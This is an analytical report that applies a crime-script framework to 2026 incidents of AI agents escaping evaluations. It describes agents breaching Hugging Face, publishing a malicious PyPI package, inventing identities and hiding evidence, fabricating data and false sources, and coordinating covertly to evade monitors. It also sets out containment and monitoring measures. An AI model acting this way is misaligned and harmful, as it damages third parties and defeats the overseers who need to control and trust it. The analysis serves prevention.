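Investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face infers that the agents were trying to "steal the test solutions". OpenAI likewise describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were looking for clues about how the scorer worked.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they warn that the two motives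 were often hard to separate.

The more persuasive evidence is that the agents could already generate a flag for any task, so they had little need to steal one. Many were also confident that their task had no legitimate solution. Hugging Face could not easily have known this from its logs, because an agent looking for answers might open the same dataset of earlier attempts as one looking for clues.

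The written reasoning contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion that the models may not have regarded what they did as cheating. One agent noted, for example, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

The script is the same whichever account is right, and the difference hardly matters for Hugging Face, which could revoke the credentials either way. It matters more for OpenAI, because hiding the solutions would remove the reason to attack only for agents that wanted answers. Telling agents truthfully how they were scored might have ended the search for clues, but only because they would then have submitted the flags they had and spoiled the test results. Neither change would have given an agent with an impossible task an honest way to finish it.

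The classification also found that 66 of the 100 agents had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. This is closer to power-seeking than a search for answers. But the agents were still mostly thinking about the test, and neither report shows that they wanted the resources for their own sake.

### Where the script fits badly

No single agent went through all the scenes. One found the credentials, another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and others spread through its systems. An agent that discovered the board that afternoon could start at the doing scene, because the credentials and instructions were already there. Stopping the employee at any scene would have ended the council invoice fraud, but stopping one agent here would have achieved little once it had posted what it knew. This is also a problem for theories built around an individual offender.

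The script has no scene for posting to the board. An agent that shares a credential may move hundreds of others several scenes ahead without advancing its own sequence. The simplest correction is to add a sharing step after any scene that produces something reusable, such as a password or a working program. This makes the board an intervention point. Closing it would have forced agents to repeat one another's work, at least for a while, though they had also found other places to leave messages.

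Roles also emerged along the way. An agent that called itself PHASEONE (OpenAI redacted the suffix) happened to have the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave its notes to PHASEONE, which then began assigning work to other agents and sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Different agents later coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. An analyst could not have listed this cast in advance, because nobody had appointed a leader.

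At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but don't know why. Activity fell sharply, but losing these coordinators did not end the attack, and the remaining agents still copied source code the next day. This is weak evidence about the effect of removing coordinators, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

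The scenes were also less orderly than they appear in the table. Agents worked on several in parallel, and on July 13 they returned to the package repository and took administrator control of it again. The intrusion was also a kind of preparation, since its purpose was to help the agents cheat on a test. An analyst would miss the impossible tasks by starting the script at Hugging Face's servers, but might treat the break-in as a detail if the script started with the test.

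The earlier script marked the postcondition, in which access outlasts the task, as imagined, but something close to it happened on July 19. Agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator control. The access had outlasted the agents that obtained it, although it passed to different agents and the first group may never have planned that. The exit scene remains imagined. Agents ran commands on outside computers, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe any of them moving a model there, so they still depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running.

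## What three other sets of incidents add

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked in a large group and were trying to pass a hacking test, so that case is a poor guide to how an agent behaves alone or on an ordinary task. Three other sets of incidents from 2026 provide some evidence about those situations. Two come from hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic, in which agents mostly worked alone. In the third, agents were only trying to collect public data.

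### A maintainer who refused the code

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools, so none had to escape from anything to get online. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the 122 runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

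In the most serious sequence, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and domain records.

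The maintainer acted as a capable guardian, while AISI's own control worked later and partly by luck. The agent used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get round restrictions on GitHub, and the unusual traffic set off a security alert on July 28. Staff ended every run within an hour. Displacement to another method usually puts the defender at a disadvantage, but here the new method was easier to notice than the old one.

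One agent also left public messages on GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. The keys from the Hugging Face attack may have been left behind by accident, but this agent apparently meant others to use what it left.

The 19 actions can't be treated as a rate because, according to AISI, they cluster into a few connected behaviours, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Counting runs is somewhat better. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. But the runs were not independent either, because some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind.

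AISI lists four causes. The agents pursued their goal persistently. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that nothing within the rules would solve it. The agents had open internet access, and no monitoring was designed to watch the test as it ran. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI adds that the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behavior, since some agents behaved this way even with the instructions they needed. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

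### Four exercises that reached real companies

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth in a longer assessment on September 9. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look. Each instance worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

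Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. The same company was attacked in three other runs of the exercise. An internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other machines, broke into one, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

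An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to abort seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. A document in its exercise said that employees would install a certain software package from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, but no such package existed. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and getting one seemed to require a telephone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, but failed. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

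The agent took about 1,300 actions between the decision and the publication, so PyPI's registration checks delayed it for a long time, and anyone watching would have had ample warning. Fifteen outside systems then installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

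### Which cues stopped the agents

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had tested that explanation by resampling, which means editing what a model has just seen at a chosen point in the transcript, restarting the model from there, and recording what it does next.

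Evidence about permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior far more than evidence that the company was real. The model knew the company was real and assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic replayed the discovery unchanged, the model acted against the company about 69 percent of the time. Adding a registration record for a long-established business left the rate about the same, at 67 percent. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and nearly all of those actions were read-only. A firm note in the user's turn cut it to zero.

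Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When stronger signs of a real network were added at the point where it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22 percent of replays. A reminder of the exercise's scope stopped it 90 percent of the time right after the reminder, but only 40 percent of the time once the model had taken three more turns. A rule in the opening prompt may therefore have little effect a thousand actions later.

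Anthropic also told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that started when its target went down, the model took this exit within four turns every time. In replays that started later, after it had debated whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. The measure therefore worked better when it was introduced one scene earlier. Because the replays start partway through a run and use simulated network responses, the differences between conditions are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

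Anthropic built simulated exercises to compare models. Some had no solution within the rules, and others required an agent to probe or break out of its sandbox to finish. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
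| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic stresses that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, which is true in both columns. But in the first column they did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the improvement there is a recovery from one unusually bad model. Only attempts to leave the sandbox declined more or less steadily. The company suspects that Mythos 5 did badly partly because Anthropic removed some early training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that it was blocked. Employees had found the version trained without them more usable, but Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake.

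The percentages probably overstate what would happen elsewhere, since the software running the exercises tried to draw out bad behaviour. In the first exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 had wrongly said that the real internet was simulated.

### Ordinary requests for public data

The third set of incidents comes from *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation Transluce. The report draws on the public records of a web security service that scans addresses people submit to it. Agents had used the service as a relay to reach parts of the internet closed to them. Nobody had asked them to hack anything, but on three occasions in May and June they tried to hack providers of public data: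 the University of New Mexico, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The report links at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

The Australian case shows the order of events most clearly. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that a protective service blocked a dataset download, and minutes later the agent probed the site for a flaw that would let it run its own code. The probe failed, and the agent then fetched the same file, which was public anyway, from a server the institute used for unreleased work.

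A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, reported two more failed attempts, against a US Department of Education database and Canada's national archive. They found no agents in their data that reached anything non-public, but outside records cover only part of what an agent did. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, reported that Australia had disclosed an intrusion in which an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public government information.

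OpenAI's county earnings case, from May 15, followed a similar sequence inside a developer, with a leaked API key (an access code) in place of the probe. The model also invented values and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found similar behavior on the open web, where agents were searching for exposed keys and reusing them to pull figures from an FBI crime-statistics site.

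Models from more than two developers have shown this behaviour. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October report that models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get past registration and bot checks during public benchmark runs. The report did not establish that any of them succeeded.

### The cases side by side

The table sorts the main events into Cornish's scenes. It leaves out the exit scene, because no agent found a way to run without its operator.

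| Scene | AISI's tests | Anthropic: malicious package | Anthropic: other three incidents | Australian health data | Leaked API key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Researched maintainers | Found credentials inside the exercise | Worked on the intended target | No step recorded | No step recorded |
| Entry | Already had internet access | Used those credentials to reach the internet | Found the open connection | Went through urlquery.net | Already had web access |
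| Precondition | Opened accounts under invented names | Opened email and PyPI accounts | No step recorded | No step recorded | Tried throwaway email addresses |
| Instrumental precondition | Chose an open-source project | Chose the missing package's name | Took outside systems for targets | Sought a blocked dataset | Searched GitHub for keys |
| Instrumental initiation | Submitted malicious code | Published the package | Tried passwords and known weaknesses | Probed the site | Tried a leaked key |
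| Instrumental actualisation | Failed: the maintainer refused | Received a scanner's credentials | Got in | Probe failed | Logged in |
| Doing | Not reached | Entered a company's database | Copied data; one deleted an account | Got the file from another server | Got no data; made up values |
| Postcondition | Edited earlier activity; left accounts for other agents | Prepared another package | Two made it easier to get back in | No step recorded | Claimed a false source |

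The most consistent feature is that agents looked for another way after the legitimate one failed. The obstacle might be a machine that had shut down, a blocked download or a puzzle the agent could not solve. Lemieux and Abouzeid's central argument is that in each set of incidents an agent found the approved route blocked and substituted its own. This slightly overstates the pattern, because some of AISI's agents left a route that worked. Anthropic also thinks that publishing a package may have been the intended solution to Mythos 5's exercise, in which case the agent reached a real registry by following the approved route.

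Usable credentials or accounts also appear in most of the cases, as the script predicted. The registration scene looks more useful here than it did in the Hugging Face intrusion, where stolen credentials let agents skip it. Agents used invented or disposable details in three of the five columns. Mythos 5 got through in two of those three, so registration checks may be better at giving warning than at keeping agents out.

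Persistence is also common, but it sometimes has an external cause. Opus 4.6 asked to stop, but it kept going because the exit was broken.

Other features vary a good deal. No agent at AISI had to break out of a sandbox, and Anthropic's agents used a connection left open by mistake. AISI found both coordination and attempts to hide evidence, while Anthropic found neither. AISI's agent deceived a stranger to get its code accepted, whereas the model with the leaked key deceived the person who had asked for the data.

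The similarities between AISI's tests and Anthropic's exercises are weaker evidence than they look, because the worst behaviour in both came from the same unusual model, Mythos 5, rather than from two models going wrong independently. The data-retrieval cases are more helpful because they involve other models and tasks that don't include hacking.

### How the cases came to light

This collection includes only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed, so a developer that searches hard and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion, and its first search missed the January incident, which it found in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected anything. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an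 abandoned German wiki as a message board only after Reuters reported it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more such sites within hours.

The collection also has no negative cases, as Lemieux and Abouzeid point out. Agents presumably meet dead ends every day and report them honestly, but nobody writes incident reports about those cases. Without them, we can't tell how much a blocked route raises the chance that an agent will take an unsanctioned one. Anthropic's replay with a penalty-free exit is better evidence than any number of further incidents, because it changes one condition and holds the others constant.

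Lemieux and Abouzeid find a usable denominator only in AISI's report. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. But the 141,006 include every run in which Claude might have had a connection, whether or not its task had gone wrong. The rate could be far higher among runs with an open connection and an unreachable target. Anthropic's later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar severity. That is reassuring about how often such cases occur at Anthropic, though Claude did much of the reading.

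Nearly all the agents were in tests or training, and the hacking tests ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's first three incidents. Such filters may be less effective against an agent that only has to fetch a dataset, since its instructions don't mention an attack.

### Whether this counts as power-seeking

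Much of this conduct meets the script's definition of power-seeking, which covers gaining or keeping access beyond what was authorised. Agents entered databases, used other people's credentials and opened accounts under false names. Mythos 5 looked for money so that it could get a telephone number, then use the number to get an email address, the address to open an account and the account to get a flag. This is the kind of instrumental reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described, with the assigned task as the final goal.

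The definition also covers an agent that fetched a public file from the wrong server. Counting that case alongside the break-ins would make power-seeking look common without making it more worrying. A count of incidents is therefore less informative than how far each agent got through the script and what it then did with its access.

By that measure, the incidents show little sign of a wish for lasting power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercises, and AISI concludes that its agents acted to complete their task. Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its own run, which is close to the opposite of resisting shutdown. The strongest contrary evidence is that an AISI agent disguised its activity when challenged, since avoiding correction is part of the definition. But it was hiding from a project's maintainers, and AISI does not report that it tried to hide from the people running the test.

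The way the runs ended limits what anyone can conclude about the agents' later intentions. Opus 4.6 used up its budget, Opus 4.7 lost its access when the company's system stopped responding, and Mythos 5 ran out of time while preparing a second attack. Only the internal research model withdrew on its own, and when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions just 5.5 percent of the time.

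## Preventive measures at each stage and who can apply them

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid compare criminological theories with the year's incidents, then draw remedies from the theories that match best. How much confidence those remedies deserve depends partly on what the study's ratings mean.

### How Lemieux and Abouzeid rated the theories

They coded 18 incidents from February to September 2026, each with an accessible primary source. They excluded cases known only from press coverage and cases in which a human directed the misuse. The best-known incidents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. The rest fall into four clusters: crossing boundaries or inventing data, concealing mistakes, passing techniques between agents, and conflicts over whose interests an agent should serve. The total of 18 is hard to reproduce because the labels in their main table add up to at least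 21, and the inventory that should reconcile the numbers is in supplementary material. The discrepancy matters little because they don't calculate any rates.

Each theory was tested by listing what an observer should see if it applied to AI agents, then looking for those signs in the records. A theory was rated a "fit" if a primary source directly documented the expected sign and an autonomous agent had very probably acted. It was rated "partial" if the sign had to be inferred or was found only in controlled settings, and a "breakdown" if the theory needs an assumption that the record contradicts.

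| Theory | How it explains crime | Result for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Routine activity and situational prevention | Opportunities, and nobody able to intervene | Fit |
| Differential opportunity | Illegitimate means within reach | Fit |
| Goal–means strain | A prized goal and blocked legitimate means | Partial |
| Bounded rational choice | A rough weighing of gains and costs | Partial: agents compare options but bear no cost |
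| General strain | Anger and other negative emotions | Does not transfer |
| Social control | Bonds to other people and to society | Breakdown: only belief has a counterpart |

Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish three levels of claim about a theory. The lowest, structural correspondence, means only that events follow the pattern the theory describes. Explanatory plausibility requires the theory to explain those events at least as well as its rivals do, and causal support requires evidence that separates it from those rivals. An agent that meets a firewall and then tries a leaked password follows the sequence in Robert Merton's 1938 strain theory, in which people who can't reach a goal by accepted means substitute their own. But an agent that had learned to hack its reward might do the same. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to give agents matched solvable and unsolvable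 tasks under identical safeguards.

The ranking also reflects how much each theory assumes. Routine activity theory takes the supply of likely offenders for granted, so no discovery about an agent's motives could contradict it. A theory based on anger is much easier to refute. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that reward hacking explains the nine invented earnings figures at least as well as strain does, but think strain theory is still useful because it directs attention to the blocked route as well as the score.

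The study is a plausibility probe, a preliminary check on whether a theory deserves a full test. Evidence for particular remedies therefore has to come from elsewhere, mostly from developers' own experiments and from what happened after they made changes.

### Making escape harder

A developer can increase the effort an agent needs by isolating the computer it works on and giving each task a credential that opens only what the task requires. Isolation acts on the entry scene, while a narrow credential matters later, when an agent that has got in tries to gain control of something. For example, OpenAI's agents started from a shared login when they gained administrator control of the package repository.

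OpenAI no longer trains its frontier (most advanced) models with live internet access. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes the offline environment that replaces it. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, lists three barriers around research workloads: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that separates the work from the underlying hardware, and a network boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), breaking one barrier should not by itself open a path to the internet.

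That requirement is sensible because individual barriers do break. When OpenAI had its own models attack the new environment, they found several ways out of the virtual machines and onto the computers underneath. An agent had also escaped outside of such tests on September 20, when it was training on a search task and used a gap in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of that attack, says that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep looking for holes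 if their motives stay the same.

Isolation also makes training harder and delays research. Models have to practise searching, operating websites and using software, so OpenAI copied and indexed a large number of web pages for them to use offline. A copied page can't process an order or create an account, so this training presumably prepares models less well for tasks that require either. OpenAI also paused many research workloads until it could move them into the new environment, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research".

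The likely displacement is that agents switch to a different channel. In OpenAI's tests, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to signal each other through shared hardware. After OpenAI began monitoring that method, the agents used shared storage instead.

### Watching agents and stopping them

The second group of techniques increases an offender's risk. A burglar who notices a camera may go home because he fears arrest. For an AI agent, the more dependable benefit of monitoring is that someone can interrupt the agent, whether or not it expects to be watched. Monitoring can work in any scene that leaves a record, so it can make up for a failed barrier.

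OpenAI describes a system in which inexpensive detectors check a model continuously and refer suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If each part works as intended, a serious breach should last little more than an hour after the monitoring system detects it. In July, that would have been fast enough to stop the agents after they found the leaked credentials but before they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

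In the September escape, detection worked well but the automatic shutdown failed. The monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert. Even instant detection would have shortened the episode by less than a tenth.

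OpenAI's faster stopping system, called Control Room, acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it does not depend on researchers having built a stop function into their own programs. For frontier research, the model's output also stops if Control Room fails. However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, so a faster switch would have made no difference on June 27, when staff chose to let the run continue.

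OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. False alarms also interrupt honest work, especially under a rule that staff should pause when they are unsure.

Here the displacement may be from visible to hidden misconduct. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment that penalised models for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning. The models learned to hide their intentions and continued to misbehave. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore want developers to keep monitoring separate from the reward, using an alarm to stop a job but not to lower its score. Developers then lose a convenient source of training data but keep a record that is more likely to be informative.

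### Changing what the scorer rewards

Measures in the reward group target the payoff in the doing scene. One OpenAI model uploaded its own file to the internet to cite it as a source. Another agent, assigned to recreate a software package, used a flaw in its testing interface to access the original, copied it and received a high reward. A scorer that checks only the finished answer can't distinguish these results from honest ones, so OpenAI is using more scorers that also evaluate how an agent completed a task.

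During training, this affects future behaviour as well as the current task. In the summaries that carried information forward through a long task, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to conceal mistakes. OpenAI suspects that deceptive answers had earned higher scores. A monitor caught the practice six weeks later, but the monitor covered only 20 percent of samples. A better scorer might never have rewarded the practice, although nobody has tested this change alone.

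Judging an agent's method takes more work than checking its answer, and the scorer may mark down an honest solution that its designers didn't anticipate. Checking the method can also give the agent a new target, and a real check could keep agents attacking just as the imaginary one did in July. Developers who add such a check also need to keep the scorer, and information about how to deceive it, out of the agent's reach.

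### Giving agents an honest way to stop

An impossible task is the clearest provocation in the 2026 incidents, and OpenAI's account begins with it. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through the package repository. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file in the repository, four days before another agent posted the first note asking for help.

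A developer can remove this sort of provocation by checking that a task's materials are available before assigning it. If some tasks may still be impossible, the developer can reward agents for reporting the problem or stopping. Both measures apply in the preparation scene, while the agent is still doing legitimate work. The best evidence for letting agents stop without penalty still comes from Anthropic's replays, in which a model stopped much more often when it was given that option early.

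Making it too easy to exit a task produces agents that give up on difficult work. Anthropic's employees preferred a version of Mythos 5 trained with less encouragement to accept being blocked, and OpenAI also values persistence. Developers also cannot simply delete every task that no model has solved, because those tasks are the most likely to reveal a large improvement in ability.

Displacement is likely to take the form of false reports, because an agent that earns credit for identifying broken tasks may learn to describe a tedious task as broken. OpenAI words this carefully, saying its scorers are meant to reward agents for identifying broken tasks correctly.

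### Stating what is in scope

Rules remove excuses, and they matter most when an agent is choosing a target. Anthropic incorrectly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that this statement worked as permission, because the models could treat anything they reached as part of the exercise.

A good rule must also specify who can change it. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This training would also weaken the sharing step that made the intrusion spread quickly.

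Anthropic's replays support the use of clear rules, although the rules' effect faded as the model took more steps. OpenAI's evidence is more striking but harder to interpret. It tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that such comparisons test several changes together in one setting, so they don't validate any single technique.

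A scope statement takes little effort to write but more to keep accurate, because a strict list blocks legitimate work that its author forgot to include. An agent may also respond to a rule by reclassifying the target, as Opus 4.7 did when it assumed that a real company was part of its exercise, so a rule works better with a technical limit that doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation.

### Who controls what

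No single organisation can apply all these measures. The table adapts Lemieux and Abouzeid's allocation of control to the script's scenes.

| Controller | Role | What it can change | Earliest scene it can affect | A gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Handler; place manager of its own sandbox | Training, scorers, monitoring, credentials | Preparation | OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the July tests |
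| Evaluator | Place manager of the test; second handler | Isolation, scope, live monitoring | Preparation | Anthropic's partner left an internet connection open |
| Operator | Handler of an agent in use | Instructions, permissions, budget | Preparation | Old instructions let an Anthropic employee's sub-agents bypass permission checks |
| Package registry, platform or cloud provider | Place manager | Accounts, payments, hosted programs | Precondition | PyPI had not blocked a disposable email provider |
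| Potential victim | Guardian | Exposed credentials, servers, alarms | Instrumental precondition | Hugging Face's security software detected the attack but did not call the staff on duty |

Lemieux and Abouzeid give developers the main responsibility for preventing most types of incident, because developers usually act as handlers. They assign no responsibility to the AI system because it controls none of the conditions that produced its behaviour. Developers are therefore responsible for teaching a model to stop safely, even though the model carries out that step.

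There is much less evidence about operators. In the study's one deployed case, an agent on a platform called OpenClaw published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of a Python library who had rejected its code. The operator was initially anonymous, so the volunteer could not contact them. Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence that the agent acted autonomously.

### The dead end and the new account

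Lemieux and Abouzeid judge that the easiest point to intervene in the leaked-key case was just after the legitimate route failed, and in AISI's most serious case, when false identities were created. They base this on where a small change would have interrupted the sequence, and don't compare the costs of different measures.

Developers have strong reasons to act at the dead end. It comes before any outsider suffers harm, and the same training can prepare an agent for many kinds of obstacle. Examples continue to appear, such as the model described in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026), which looked for another way onto the internet after its permitted connection failed.

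Agents run into errors constantly in ordinary work, and usually the right response is to try something else. Alerting a person after every failed download would take a lot of staff time. A more practical measure is to train agents to recognise which alternatives they may use and to report when none remains. This would still not cover the agents at AISI that abandoned a working route. Where the obstacle is a dead link, a developer could find it with even less effort by testing the task beforehand.

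Account checks have the advantage of applying to agents from every developer, including those with poor safeguards, and to human fraudsters. A package registry can detect a registration from a disposable email address even though it can't tell whether an agent's task has become impossible. Adding one more email provider to PyPI's blocklist would have taken little effort, but Mythos 5 would probably have looked for yet another provider. A blocklist also does nothing against an agent that uses someone else's credentials. Stricter checks, such as requiring a telephone number, would exclude some honest users.

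The stage where prevention takes the least effort therefore depends on who applies it. A developer can do most at the dead end, while a registry that serves thousands of strangers has to start with their accounts. Delaying registration, as PyPI did with Mythos 5, is also more useful if someone is watching.

### Ability to prevent, blame and legal duty

The Australian health institute could have prevented an agent from fetching its file by protecting the server it used for unreleased work. This doesn't make the institute responsible for the agent's conduct. Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish what they call active responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from blame and legal liability. If someone controls a system, that is a reason to consider giving them this duty. Whether a victim has it depends on the victim's resources, whether the burden would be proportionate, and whether there is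 a separate legal or contractual obligation.

Legal duties to report incidents cover only some of the organisations that could prevent them. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the incidents they studied fall outside California's definition, though they leave the question to proper legal analysis. The European Union requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these rules may not cover the research model behind most of the July activity, a model OpenAI never intended to release.

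OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, organisations that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. This would give many of those who can prevent harm a legal duty to do so. It would also spread that duty well beyond the developer, which suits OpenAI. The incidents partly support the proposal, since weak controls at several organisations helped the agents. They more strongly support starting with developers, because Hugging Face could not have repaired an impossible task or stopped an agent on OpenAI's computers.

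### Where OpenAI's changes fall in the script

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, groups the company's safeguards into four layers: alignment (training a model to behave as intended), isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. OpenAI relies on them to different degrees in research, internal use and public release.

The research safeguards cover the early scenes well. Offline training addresses entry. Removing shared services and unnecessary privileges leaves agents less to use in preparation, and continuous monitoring could catch attempts that get past these barriers. OpenAI puts isolation first at this stage because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet reliably prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 reports three reasons for the tighter controls. Research models have not finished their safety training, they take huge numbers of actions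 that no person checks individually, and some experiments are larger than anything OpenAI offers the public. In one experiment, 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

In September, OpenAI also proposed an even earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training that uses rewards), though it describes fully rigorous arguments as an aspiration. Reviewers could then check whether the tasks are solvable and who has authority to stop the run before an agent takes its first step.

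The balance of preventive measures changes when employees start using a model for real work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so the entry scene is open by design. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tends to evade security limits. Afterwards, OpenAI relies more on filters, a system that refers risky coding actions back to the employee, and monitoring for data leaving the company. These measures mostly apply once an agent has chosen a target or is using its access.

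After public release, OpenAI adds investigations that connect suspicious activity across several accounts. These investigations may prevent a repeat, but they often begin after the doing scene. Alignment training is the main early safeguard that stays with the model throughout. A released model with a browser already has the internet access that OpenAI's agents could get only by exploiting a flaw.

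## Estimating what an intervention achieves

A developer may know which scene a safeguard affects without knowing how much risk it removes. Two short formulas give a first estimate, one for a script with a single route and one for a script with several.

### One route and several routes

When every scene has to succeed before the next can start, the chance of completing the script is the product of the chances of the scenes, each given that the earlier ones succeeded:

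P(completion) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

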